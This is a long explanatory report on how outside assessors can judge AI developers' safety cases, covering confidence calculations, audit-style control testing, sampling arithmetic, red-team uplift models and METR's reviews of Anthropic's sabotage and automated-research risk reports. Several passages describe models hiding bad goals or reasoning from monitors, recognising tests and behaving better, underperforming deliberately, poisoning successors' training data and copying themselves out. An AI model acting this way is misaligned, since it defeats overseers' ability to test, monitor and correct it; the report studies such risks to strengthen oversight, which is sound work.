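Calculating confidence required a probability for each of the lowest-level claims, given its evidence. Some of these probabilities are easy to assign. For example, a claim that the model scored below a certain level on a test can be checked against the recorded score. Others are harder because the claim is a forecast, for instance that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day.

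For the forecasts, they proposed the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise. They had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if its estimates converged. Copies that changed their answers least got the most weight.

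In a trial on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than those of the site's human forecasters. Barrett and colleagues call this result preliminary. The questions were on general topics, and the panel did poorly on some that depended on recent political events.

They assumed figures for the lowest claims instead of asking the panel. They asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters from the published template for the argument was to hold up. Seven scored between 62% and 73%. These included the possibilities that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, that testers under pressure may choose biased tasks, and that attackers may have data the testers lack. The eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, scored 19%.

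These figures deserve little weight. Fifty copies of one model share the same blind spots, even when given different job titles. The panel's figures for seven quite different doubts were within eleven points of each other, which suggests that it barely distinguished between them. A language model's opinion on whether language models scheme is also a poor basis for deciding how far to trust a test that a scheming model could fail on purpose.

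Barrett and colleagues assumed 60% confidence in fast detection given the evidence, 90% in the update and 80% in the shutdown. They also assumed figures for four conditions, such as that a drill of the shutdown resembled a real emergency. Multiplying the seven figures gives about 17%. Adding up the seven doubts instead gives more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. To be 95% confident in this small fragment of the safety case, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts, and the full case has many more parts.

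The 17% is based on assumed numbers and isn't a finding about a real model, but those numbers did help to rank the doubts. If the team could answer the doubt about slow detection, confidence would rise from 17% to 25%. Answering the doubt about executives' reluctance to shut the model down would raise it only to 20%. That is a reason to look into detection first, though an assessor can vary the assumptions to see whether the order changes.

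### The checklist and the report to executives

Barrett and colleagues also wrote a checklist to help a developer find defeaters. It covers faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in the argument and its writers' biases. One item is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, since "uplift" might mean something stricter at the top of an argument than further down. Another is whether the team looked for evidence against its claim. In one example, a team notices that its test tasks are unusually hard, which would make any model look incapable, and replaces them with easier ones. In another, a team lowers its confidence in its own tests because other tests of the same type had failed to elicit an ability.

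The team would go through the list itself, then have colleagues from outside the team challenge the case, and then have people from outside the organization do the same. The questions about bias and wording are useful because an assessor can ask to see what changed as a result. Some of the others are hard to use. Any developer can satisfy "Have you acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable?" by writing one sentence. Another question is whether the developer has mitigated all possible "black swan" events, and none can honestly answer yes.

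For reports to executives, they recommend a chart with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. Calculated confidence is low in their sample chart, and they expect an executive would rightly ask why. Separate ratings are sensible because they prevent strong reasoning from making up for thin evidence. They would also state the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, since people take more risks when they hear "90% safe" than when they hear "10% unsafe". They suggest testing the charts on the people who will use them.

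### Calculations that give absurd answers

Others had doubted such calculations long before anyone applied them to AI. Graydon and Holloway (2016), who worked at NASA, examined twelve published techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Most proposers had supported their technique with one worked example that gave a believable answer. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and checked whether the answers were still believable. They found counterexamples for nine techniques, and for the other three they had no suitable worked example to alter.

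In one example, a system has 21 hazards, with good evidence that engineers have dealt with each, and a formula calculates 80% support for the claim that the system is safe. When the evidence on one hazard is made very bad, support falls only to 77%. When nineteen of the well-handled hazards are then relabelled as a single hazard, support drops to 8%, although neither the system nor what anyone knows about it has changed. A developer could exploit such a formula by listing dozens of trivial threats alongside a serious one.

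A different technique produced 90% confidence in a system's safety when the assessor was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still produced 86% when the assessor was only 0.1% sure. Another technique scored a list of hazards partly on whether there was "information on the competency" of the people who compiled it. A list compiled by engineers with a long record of incompetence would score very well on that criterion, because the record counts as information.

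Graydon and Holloway concluded that whoever proposes a technique has to prove that it works, and that nobody had done so. They accept that their counterexamples do not show that the techniques do worse on average than experts' unaided judgement, and say that finding out would take experiments or historical studies. Unaided judgement has problems too, as the disagreements between Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers show. But a wrong number may do more damage than a poorly chosen word, because people tend to trust a number's precision.

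Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results, whether different sound arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether low scores go with more accidents. AI auditors could start with the first two checks, which don't require accident data. Repeatable results can still be wrong, however. A method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable, and the panel of GPT-4o-mini copies came close to doing that.

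### Judging soundness before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, agree that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. First, they ask whether the case is sound, which is a yes-or-no question. Every step has to follow from the claims below it, and every piece of evidence has to carry enough weight. Second, they look for defeaters and record how the developer dealt with each. Third, they ask how likely each remaining doubt is to matter and how bad the result would be.

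Only a case judged sound gets a calculated probability, which is considered mainly useful for less critical systems and for weighing the remaining doubts. The assessor finishes with a "sentencing statement", which sets out their understanding of the system, their opinion of the case, and whether deployment should go ahead.

In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this order protects their method from the counterexamples. An assessor who was 0.1% sure of a list of hazards would never judge the case sound, so there would be nothing to calculate. This answers the extreme examples well but works less well for borderline ones, because assessors still have to decide how much weight is enough, and Barrett and colleagues found that the method sets no threshold. If one assessor accepts a claim at 85% confidence and another rejects it, they reach opposite verdicts on the whole case.

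The methods for calculating confidence are also still changing. Barrett and colleagues used two formulas from the earlier work, one that multiplies confidences and one that adds up doubts. By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either for general use, because both give very low confidence for almost any large argument. However, they concluded that multiplying was right for the seven-day shutdown, where each step depends on the one before.

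AI raises two harder problems for this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be impossible to justify a machine learning system after the fact, because it lacks the kind of design that would give reasons to believe in it. Barrett and colleagues ran into the second problem when they tried to assess the risk that monitoring would miss a new kind of attack. They would have needed to know roughly what the attack could do, and nobody does. If assessors apply the standard strictly, they will probably find that no current argument about a frontier model is sound. They would be right, but a regulator could not use that verdict, or the one-in-a-billion standard, to tell which developer had come closest.

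### When to use numbers and when to use words

Practitioners seem to dislike quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety arguments, 13 of whom viewed these methods negatively and one positively. Barrett and colleagues themselves concluded that the absolute figures are not trustworthy and that comparisons between them are more useful. An assessor can use the figures to find the claim on which the argument most depends, or to decide whether another month of testing is worthwhile.

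They can also show how much it matters that the argument might be wrong. Confidence in an argument is different from the risk that the argument describes. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20, where the 95% describes the forecaster's record and not tomorrow's weather. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that combines the two:

overall risk = (chance the argument is right × risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong)

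Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is one in 10,000. The assessor is 95% confident in the argument, but thinks the risk could be one in 100 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 1,700, six times what the developer claimed. If the developer had claimed one in a million, with the same confidence, the overall risk would still be about one in 2,000. The developer would do better to make the original argument more reliable, since 99% confidence in it would bring the overall risk down to about one in 5,000.

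Both words and numbers have misled decision-makers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold. But managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, and they needed to be told that nobody knew enough to justify those estimates.

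*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) presents a language for safety arguments in which assessors state their confidence in ordinary terms such as "high". A computer treats each term as a range with blurred edges, and assessors can combine the terms by rules that a reader can inspect. Diemert and Weber demonstrated the language on one example from the car industry, so by Graydon and Holloway's standard they have not yet shown that it gives trustworthy answers.

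An assessor can reasonably use a number when there is something to count or when the number serves only to compare options. For example, testers can count how often a model known to be capable fails a test, within the statistical limits of repeated trials. It is more honest to use words when the assessor would have to invent the number and a reader might take it for a measurement. No track record shows how often frontier models hide abilities from testers, so an assessor who puts the chance at "10%" is guessing. It would be more informative to write that the tests would probably expose a capable model that tried its best, but that nobody knows whether they would expose one that deliberately underperformed.

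## Checking that the controls work

A developer that cannot rule out dangerous abilities in its model has to show that its controls will contain them. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI moved in 2025 from claiming that their models lacked dangerous capabilities to saying that their most powerful models might have them in biology. An assessor of such a model has to examine the filters, the account checks and the people who run them.

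An assessor checking a filter meant to block questions about making pathogens first asks whether it would reduce the risk enough if it worked as intended, then whether it exists in the product as the developer describes it, and finally whether it works day after day. A well-designed filter may be missing from one of the company's products, or it may be in all of them but stop working for a week after an update. A filter that runs without interruption may still be useless if its designers trained it to recognise exam questions when the danger lies in practical laboratory advice.

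### How financial auditors test a control

Auditors of company accounts face a similar task, since each company designs its own procedures for preventing errors and fraud. The American standard for this work is *AS 2201*, issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. *AS 2201* separates design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. The control operates effectively if it runs as designed and the people who carry it out have that competence and authority.

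Auditors often do a walkthrough to find out whether a control exists as described. They follow one transaction from start to finish, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff. An assessor of an AI developer could follow one suspicious request from the user's message, through the filter and the log, to the employee who decides what happens to the account.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually give. Suppose a developer promises that a trained employee will review every flagged account within a day. The weakest test is for the assessor to ask the head of the review team whether this happens, which is never enough on its own under the PCAOB's standard. Watching the team for an afternoon is better, and reading the time-stamped records is better still. The strongest test is to review some of the accounts again and check whether the employees decided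 correctly.

Three other rules carry over well. Tests that cover a longer period give more evidence. Auditors should vary their tests from year to year so the company cannot predict them. The severity of a weakness depends on what could have gone wrong, whether or not anything did. By that rule, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier would be serious even if nobody had misused the model then.

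The standard allows a control to fail occasionally and still count as effective. That is reasonable for errors in invoices, because most of them are small, but the rule carries over less well than others to AI risk controls. A control against mass harm may have to stop a single attempt, so an assessor should ask what else would have caught each failure before calling it tolerable.

### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

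Cloud providers and payroll companies use a related examination, called SOC 2, to reassure business customers about how they handle data. The *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), published by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company chooses controls to meet these criteria, and an accountant judges their design and, in some examinations, their operation. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains management's assertion about the controls and the accountant's opinion. If the accountant has tested how the controls operate, the report also describes the tests and their results.

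*SOC 2 Reports*, a guide from the accounting firm PBMares, distinguishes two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers both design and operation over a period, typically six to twelve months. A Type 1 report on the pathogen filter might establish that the filter was suitably designed on March 1, but it would not be evidence that the filter was still running on March 2.

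Answering the White House accord's question of whether the controls work requires something closer to a Type 2 examination. But AI developers change their models and filters so often that a six-month examination might cover several versions of each. If an assessor combined the results, good results from one period could hide bad results from another. It would be better to report on each version separately and to give no opinion on a version that has run for only a few days.

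A developer's existing SOC 2 report covers how well the company protects its systems and its customers' data. It does not show whether the model's risk controls work, because a company can protect that data well while its model gives some customers dangerous advice.

SOC 2 also shows how such examinations can become less rigorous. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reports that some software vendors promise results within weeks or even hours, and steer clients towards accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, the assurance firm that Desai runs, describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo. Others warn that a rushed examiner may take the client's word. These critics sell slower and more expensive examinations, so they have a financial interest in the complaint, but a customer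 can check it by comparing a few reports. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* adds that automated compliance software may confirm that a control exists without addressing whether it works against the company's particular risks.

### What a clean sample supports

An assessor can rarely check every record, so the size of the sample matters. Suppose the assessor draws 59 flagged accounts at random from the past year and finds that an employee reviewed every one properly. If 5% of reviews failed, the chance of finding no failures in the sample would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

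Quality Digest gives the general formula, n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R), where n is the number of clean records needed, C is the desired confidence and R is the share of records that should be good. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a 2015 paper on nuclear safety analysis, gives the same minimum of 59.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean records needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
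| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

If a sample of records shows no failures, auditors can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of records. For example, 300 records without a failure support a rate below 1%. Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

A clean sample of 59 is weaker evidence than it may sound, because a control that fails 2% of the time would still show no failures in about 30% of samples that size. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a companion standard on sampling, tells auditors to consider the risk that a sample makes a control look more effective than it is.

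If the assessor finds one failure, they would need 93 records in total, with no second failure among them, to support the same 5% limit. The assessor should set such a rule before starting, because adding records until the result looks acceptable leaves less confidence than the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that the assessor samples from all the relevant cases. A filter's log lists only the requests that reached it. If a fault let some requests bypass the filter, an assessor could check 10,000 log entries without finding any of them. The assessor should draw the sample from the full record of requests to the model, and can then look for each sampled request in the filter's log.

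Finally, the assessor has to be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero harmful events how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The first question matters a great deal for AI. If the person or program grading a model's answers notices only half of the dangerous ones, 59 clean results support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%, not 5%.

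Even a perfect sample of ordinary use doesn't show how well a control resists determined attackers. A filter might correctly handle 99.9% of last month's requests because almost all of them were harmless or were clumsy attempts at misuse. The assessor therefore also needs tests by people who are trying hard to get past the filter.

### Why a clean record cannot rule out a catastrophe

Software engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem when regulators asked for aircraft systems with less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a test without failures could contribute to such a claim. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of how reliable the system is, the formula is:

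chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the time the system has already run without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, the system would need to have already run for a billion, or about 114,000 years.

An observer can start with more knowledge than this, but then most of the confidence comes from the starting belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want a median time to failure of one million hours but can test for only 1,000, so they essentially have to believe in the million-hour figure before they start testing. A good record with earlier products helps less than engineers might hope, because nobody can reliably measure how similar a new program is to an old one.

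The same reasoning applies to a developer that argues its model is safe because nobody has used it to cause a catastrophe. By the formula, one year without a catastrophe gives only an even chance that the next year will also pass without one. That estimate is too pessimistic, since people know something about how rare and difficult such attacks are. But the developer then has to justify that knowledge separately, and the year without a catastrophe adds little to it. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) cites a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure. An opponent replied that the risk could be very small but never zero.

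Computers have since made it much easier to run huge numbers of tests. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that this helps with the problem of running enough tests, but think it makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. An AI developer can send a filter three million prompts in an afternoon. If another model wrote the prompts and a third graded the answers, all three million tests could miss the same kind of failure.

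Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. They say it depends on the system and the evidence. They object equally to people who use the difficulty of demonstrating reliability as an excuse for merely checking compliance with good practice. When the evidence falls short of the requirement, they see three honest options: deploy with limited confidence, openly set a less demanding requirement, or do not deploy. For someone assessing an AI system, this means reporting the failure rate that the tests can support, perhaps 1% for a filter, and presenting the much smaller figure for a catastrophe as a judgement that someone has to defend.

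### Filters that miss the same requests

Developers often point out that they have several layers of control. Suppose that two filters each miss 5% of dangerous requests. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those requests get past both, or 25 out of 10,000. But if the second filter misses exactly the requests that the first one misses, it adds nothing, and 500 out of 10,000 get through.

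Errors can overlap even when separate teams build the two filters. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which teams wrote different versions of the same program, so that one version could work where another failed. This improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every team. When one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

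Suppose two filters each miss 1% of the dangerous requests that are easy to recognise and 41% of those that are hard. If 90% of dangerous requests are easy, each filter misses 5% overall. Even if the filters err independently within each group, both miss (0.9 × 0.01²) + (0.1 × 0.41²), or about 1.7%, of dangerous requests. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates. Two filters that one company trained on the same examples would probably share even more misses.

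The assessor can measure the joint miss rate, rather than guess it, by running both filters on the same dangerous requests and counting how many get past both. By the same sampling arithmetic, the assessor needs about 1,200 requests with no joint miss to support a joint miss rate below 0.25%. Testing each filter alone on 59 requests with no misses would support only a miss rate below 5% for each. The joint test should include many hard requests, because the filters are likely to fail together on those.

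The Frontier Model Forum notes that components that work correctly on their own can create new weaknesses in combination, but that separate tests make it easier to find which component is at fault. An assessor with enough time should therefore ask for tests of the layers both together and separately.

### Testing safeguards against misuse

The UK's AI Security Institute has turned its experience of testing such controls into a general procedure, *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025). The procedure covers safeguards that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model, but not security measures that stop thieves from copying the model itself.

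1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and on what assumptions. A usage policy may forbid customers to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent customers from doing so, which is much harder to satisfy.
2. It lists the safeguards. Some stop the system from giving harmful answers, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
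3. It collects evidence that they are sufficient, for example by paying a red team, a group of people who try to get past them. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. It plans regular reassessment, since people may find new ways around a safeguard after release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and writes a justification that outsiders can criticise.

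The first step gives the assessor a standard to test against. Without one, a red team may report that it broke through the controls in forty hours, and nobody can tell whether that is reassuring or alarming.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the institute, show how a developer could answer that question. Their hypothetical developer sells access to an AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards, and wants to show that the assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. The developer uses refusal training, filters on both questions and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and daily repairs.

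The threat is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need the assistant to answer. A red team then tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each member fulfils over time. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the delay a ban would cause. It uses these results to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down.

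The developer puts this delay into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. In simplified form, it is:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the harm that would happen if the assistant did not exist. An attack's chance of success depends on how long the attacker keeps going. The attacker uses part of the available time to get past the safeguards and so makes less progress on the attack.

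The following figures are invented. Out of 100 attempts a year, 90 last one month and 10 last six months. The safeguards take up two-thirds of an attacker's time, so six months of effort achieves what two months would achieve without them.

| Situation | Chance of success after one month | Chance of success after six months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
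| Assistant without safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 0.3% | 0.03 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the added harm is $20 million a year, compared with $280 million without safeguards. The developer can check whether $20 million is within the limit it set beforehand.

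In this example, all the remaining risk comes from the ten most persistent attackers. If there were twenty of them, the added harm would double, but the red team's results would be the same. The assessor should therefore question the estimate of attackers' persistence as closely as the red team's report. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

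### Responding before the risk passes the limit

A safeguard may work on the day of release and fail later, so the safety case also depends on how fast the developer reacts. The hypothetical developer has a policy of not releasing an assistant whose estimated risk is above the limit, and of keeping the red team working after release. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the policy also requires the developer to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

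To see whether a one-month response is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit because a novice would still need a long time to carry out an attack, so a one-month response leaves a margin of two months. These figures are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet work for harms that someone could cause within days.

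The combined claim is that the risk stays below the limit if all four of these conditions hold: the novice's attack is the only serious route to harm, the tests do not underestimate the risk over the coming month, the developer responds within that month, and the safeguards stay in place.

The condition about response time looks the weakest. The main evidence that the developer will respond within a month is its own policy of doing so. Accountants would call this evidence of a control's design, but not of its operation. Clymer and colleagues recommend practice drills, and an assessor should ask for the results, including how long each drill took and whether staff knew about it in advance.

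The assessor should also check when the month begins. The formal claim counts it from when the developer identifies the danger, but in a footnote the month includes the time needed to notice the danger as well as to fix it. A company that took eleven months to notice a gap and one day to close it would satisfy the formal claim, even though the simulated risk would have passed the limit long before.

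The simulation also assumes that a failure of the safeguards does not attract more attackers. That seems optimistic if news of the failure spreads, and more attempts would shorten the three months. An assessor can ask the developer to rerun the simulation with two or five times as many attempts.

Much of the other evidence is expert judgement about whether the test requests are representative, whether attackers have other routes, and whether the estimates are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues give more concrete evidence for the quality of the red team. The developer hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them well for success, and gives them no shares in the company. The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. A developer would need new evidence to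 make that judgement about a later model.

Despite these weaknesses, the method is clearly better than listing safeguards and saying that the red team found them strong, because the developer has to state how many hours of delay it needs and why.

### Who can stop a release

Restricting access within a month requires someone with the power to do it, so auditors need to test organisational controls too. Illinois will require auditors to assess whether the senior people responsible have real authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks in four areas, including risk governance. A framework is a good source for how governance is designed, such as which officer approves a release, but poor evidence of what happens when that officer refuses.

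Sampling helps little here because important releases are rare. Suppose a developer made twelve in a year and its safety officer properly approved each one. From twelve clean cases, the assessor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22%. Showing that it is below 5% would require 59 clean cases, which would take almost five years to accumulate. The assessor should therefore examine every release and concentrate on the difficult ones.

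The most useful case is one where the safety officer objected. The assessor can read the messages from that week, find out who made the final decision, and check whether the launch date moved. If the officer has never objected, the records cannot show whether the officer's power is real, because every model may have been safe, or the officer may have known that an objection would achieve nothing. The company could partly test this with a drill, by asking the officer to withdraw a test version of a model on a weekend, without warning, and recording whether the engineers obeyed and how long it took.

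Financial auditors pay special attention to senior managers who override the company's own controls, and the PCAOB requires them to consider whether the board understands and carries out its oversight role. An AI assessor should ask for a list of every exception executives granted to the release rules and compare it with the test records and release dates, since an executive who skipped a rule may also have left the exception off the list. The assessor should also check who sets the safety officer's pay and who can dismiss them, because an officer who reports to the head of product may hesitate to delay that person's launch despite having full formal authority to do so.

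## What outside reviewers have concluded about developers' risk reports

Few outsiders have examined a real developer's argument in depth and published their conclusions. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done so most often, publishing five reviews of Anthropic's arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. In each review, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating but objected to part of the argument for it.

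| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the claim | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed | A model could hide bad aims without writing about them |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Agreed | The model may recognise tests, and little evidence limits what it can do |
| May 2026 | The risk that Opus 4.6 causes a catastrophe by automating research is very low | Agreed, on other evidence | The argument relied on a survey of 16 employees |
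| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low | Agreed | The methodology |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | Agreed | Models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic wrote the first of these reports for practice. Its models had not yet passed the capability threshold at which its policy would require a full argument about misalignment.

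*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. The report made three claims that counted against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two.

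METR's main doubt concerned hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model would have to plan any deception in its written chain of thought, where monitors would probably notice. METR replied that hiding a bad aim may take very little reasoning. Training could teach a model to avoid a subject by habit, as people learn not to mention a relative's divorce at dinner. A model might learn to recognise tests in the same way, which would weaken Anthropic's tests for bad aims. METR thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so the doubt only slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion.

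METR also uncovered an error by questioning Anthropic. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers and so could not simply repeat them. It completed only one interview before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence about a whole company, but the method is good.

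An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new, so Anthropic had dealt with at least eleven of the original 23. The final list alone therefore makes Anthropic's first attempt look better than it was. Bowman and colleagues write that the reviews also led Anthropic to revise its account of the threats and supported changes to training meant to keep models' reasoning easier to monitor. They did not accept every criticism, and published without waiting for agreement.

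METR was slightly inconsistent, calling the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. This made no practical difference in 2025, but Anthropic's later reports use the two as separate ratings, so a reviewer now has to choose between them.

### A clean test that a model might have faked

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic no longer made the plain claim that the model was unreliable at long tasks. It argued instead that:

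1. its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals;
2. its tests had found no evidence of such goals;
3. the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests;
4. limits on the model's planning and hidden reasoning would make serious harm very difficult while monitoring and security were in place.

METR agreed with the second claim, that the test result was clean, but was "uncertain" about the third. The clean result is reassuring only if the third claim is true, because a model that can hide its goals would also produce one.

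METR was doubtful because Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as tests and behaved better as a result. Other testing had also found clearly misaligned but low-severity behaviour that Anthropic's assessment of the model had missed, and METR suspected that more remained undetected.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR wanted more predictions that could turn out wrong, such as predictions of which long tasks the model could finish.

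Anthropic's private answers settled some points, but one raised a new doubt. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task unnoticed when told to do so. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried about undetected problems in the other experiments. METR was right to do both, because an error that overstates a model's danger is still evidence that errors can go undetected.

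In another case, an automated check for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had people review the unchecked tasks, which seemed no more worrying than the rest. Because of this and other details from Anthropic, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

Anthropic had listed the conditions under which its conclusion would apply to later models. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards against sabotage than Anthropic.

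### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's third review, published in May 2026, concerned AI that can do research by itself. Such an AI might make dangerous discoveries, or speed up the development of AI faster than people can manage. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued, in outline:

1. Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It was therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
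3. AI research serves as an early indicator for other fields, so the model was not close to automating those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

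The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would all have chosen it, though 45% is far from "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees surveyed first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also warned that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

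Following up only with people who gave one answer distorts the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 100 employees take a survey and 30 of them think the model meets the threshold, but one in ten people on each side misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Then 27 + 7 = 34 people answer yes. If the company contacts only those 34, it corrects the seven mistaken yes answers but misses the three mistaken no answers, so it counts 27 instead of 30. The company should contact everyone, or a random sample from both sides.

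One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short, telling METR that the person "clearly" had something different in mind. Even if so, the person had not answered the question, and an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) called this miscount a significant issue.

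The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic named ASL-4, a stricter safety level in its policy, in the title and told employees in the first line that it would use the survey as a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR did not object to telling employees the survey's purpose, but thought the framing could lead them to understate what the model could do.

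METR rated the small number of responses as only a minor issue. Even if the fifteen had been a random sample of staff, up to 18% of all staff could have disagreed with them, by the same arithmetic that applies to a clean sample of records. But a larger sample would not have fixed the more serious problem, which is that employees may not know the answer and could all share the same wrong impression. METR's earlier randomised trials with programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might do with better tools.

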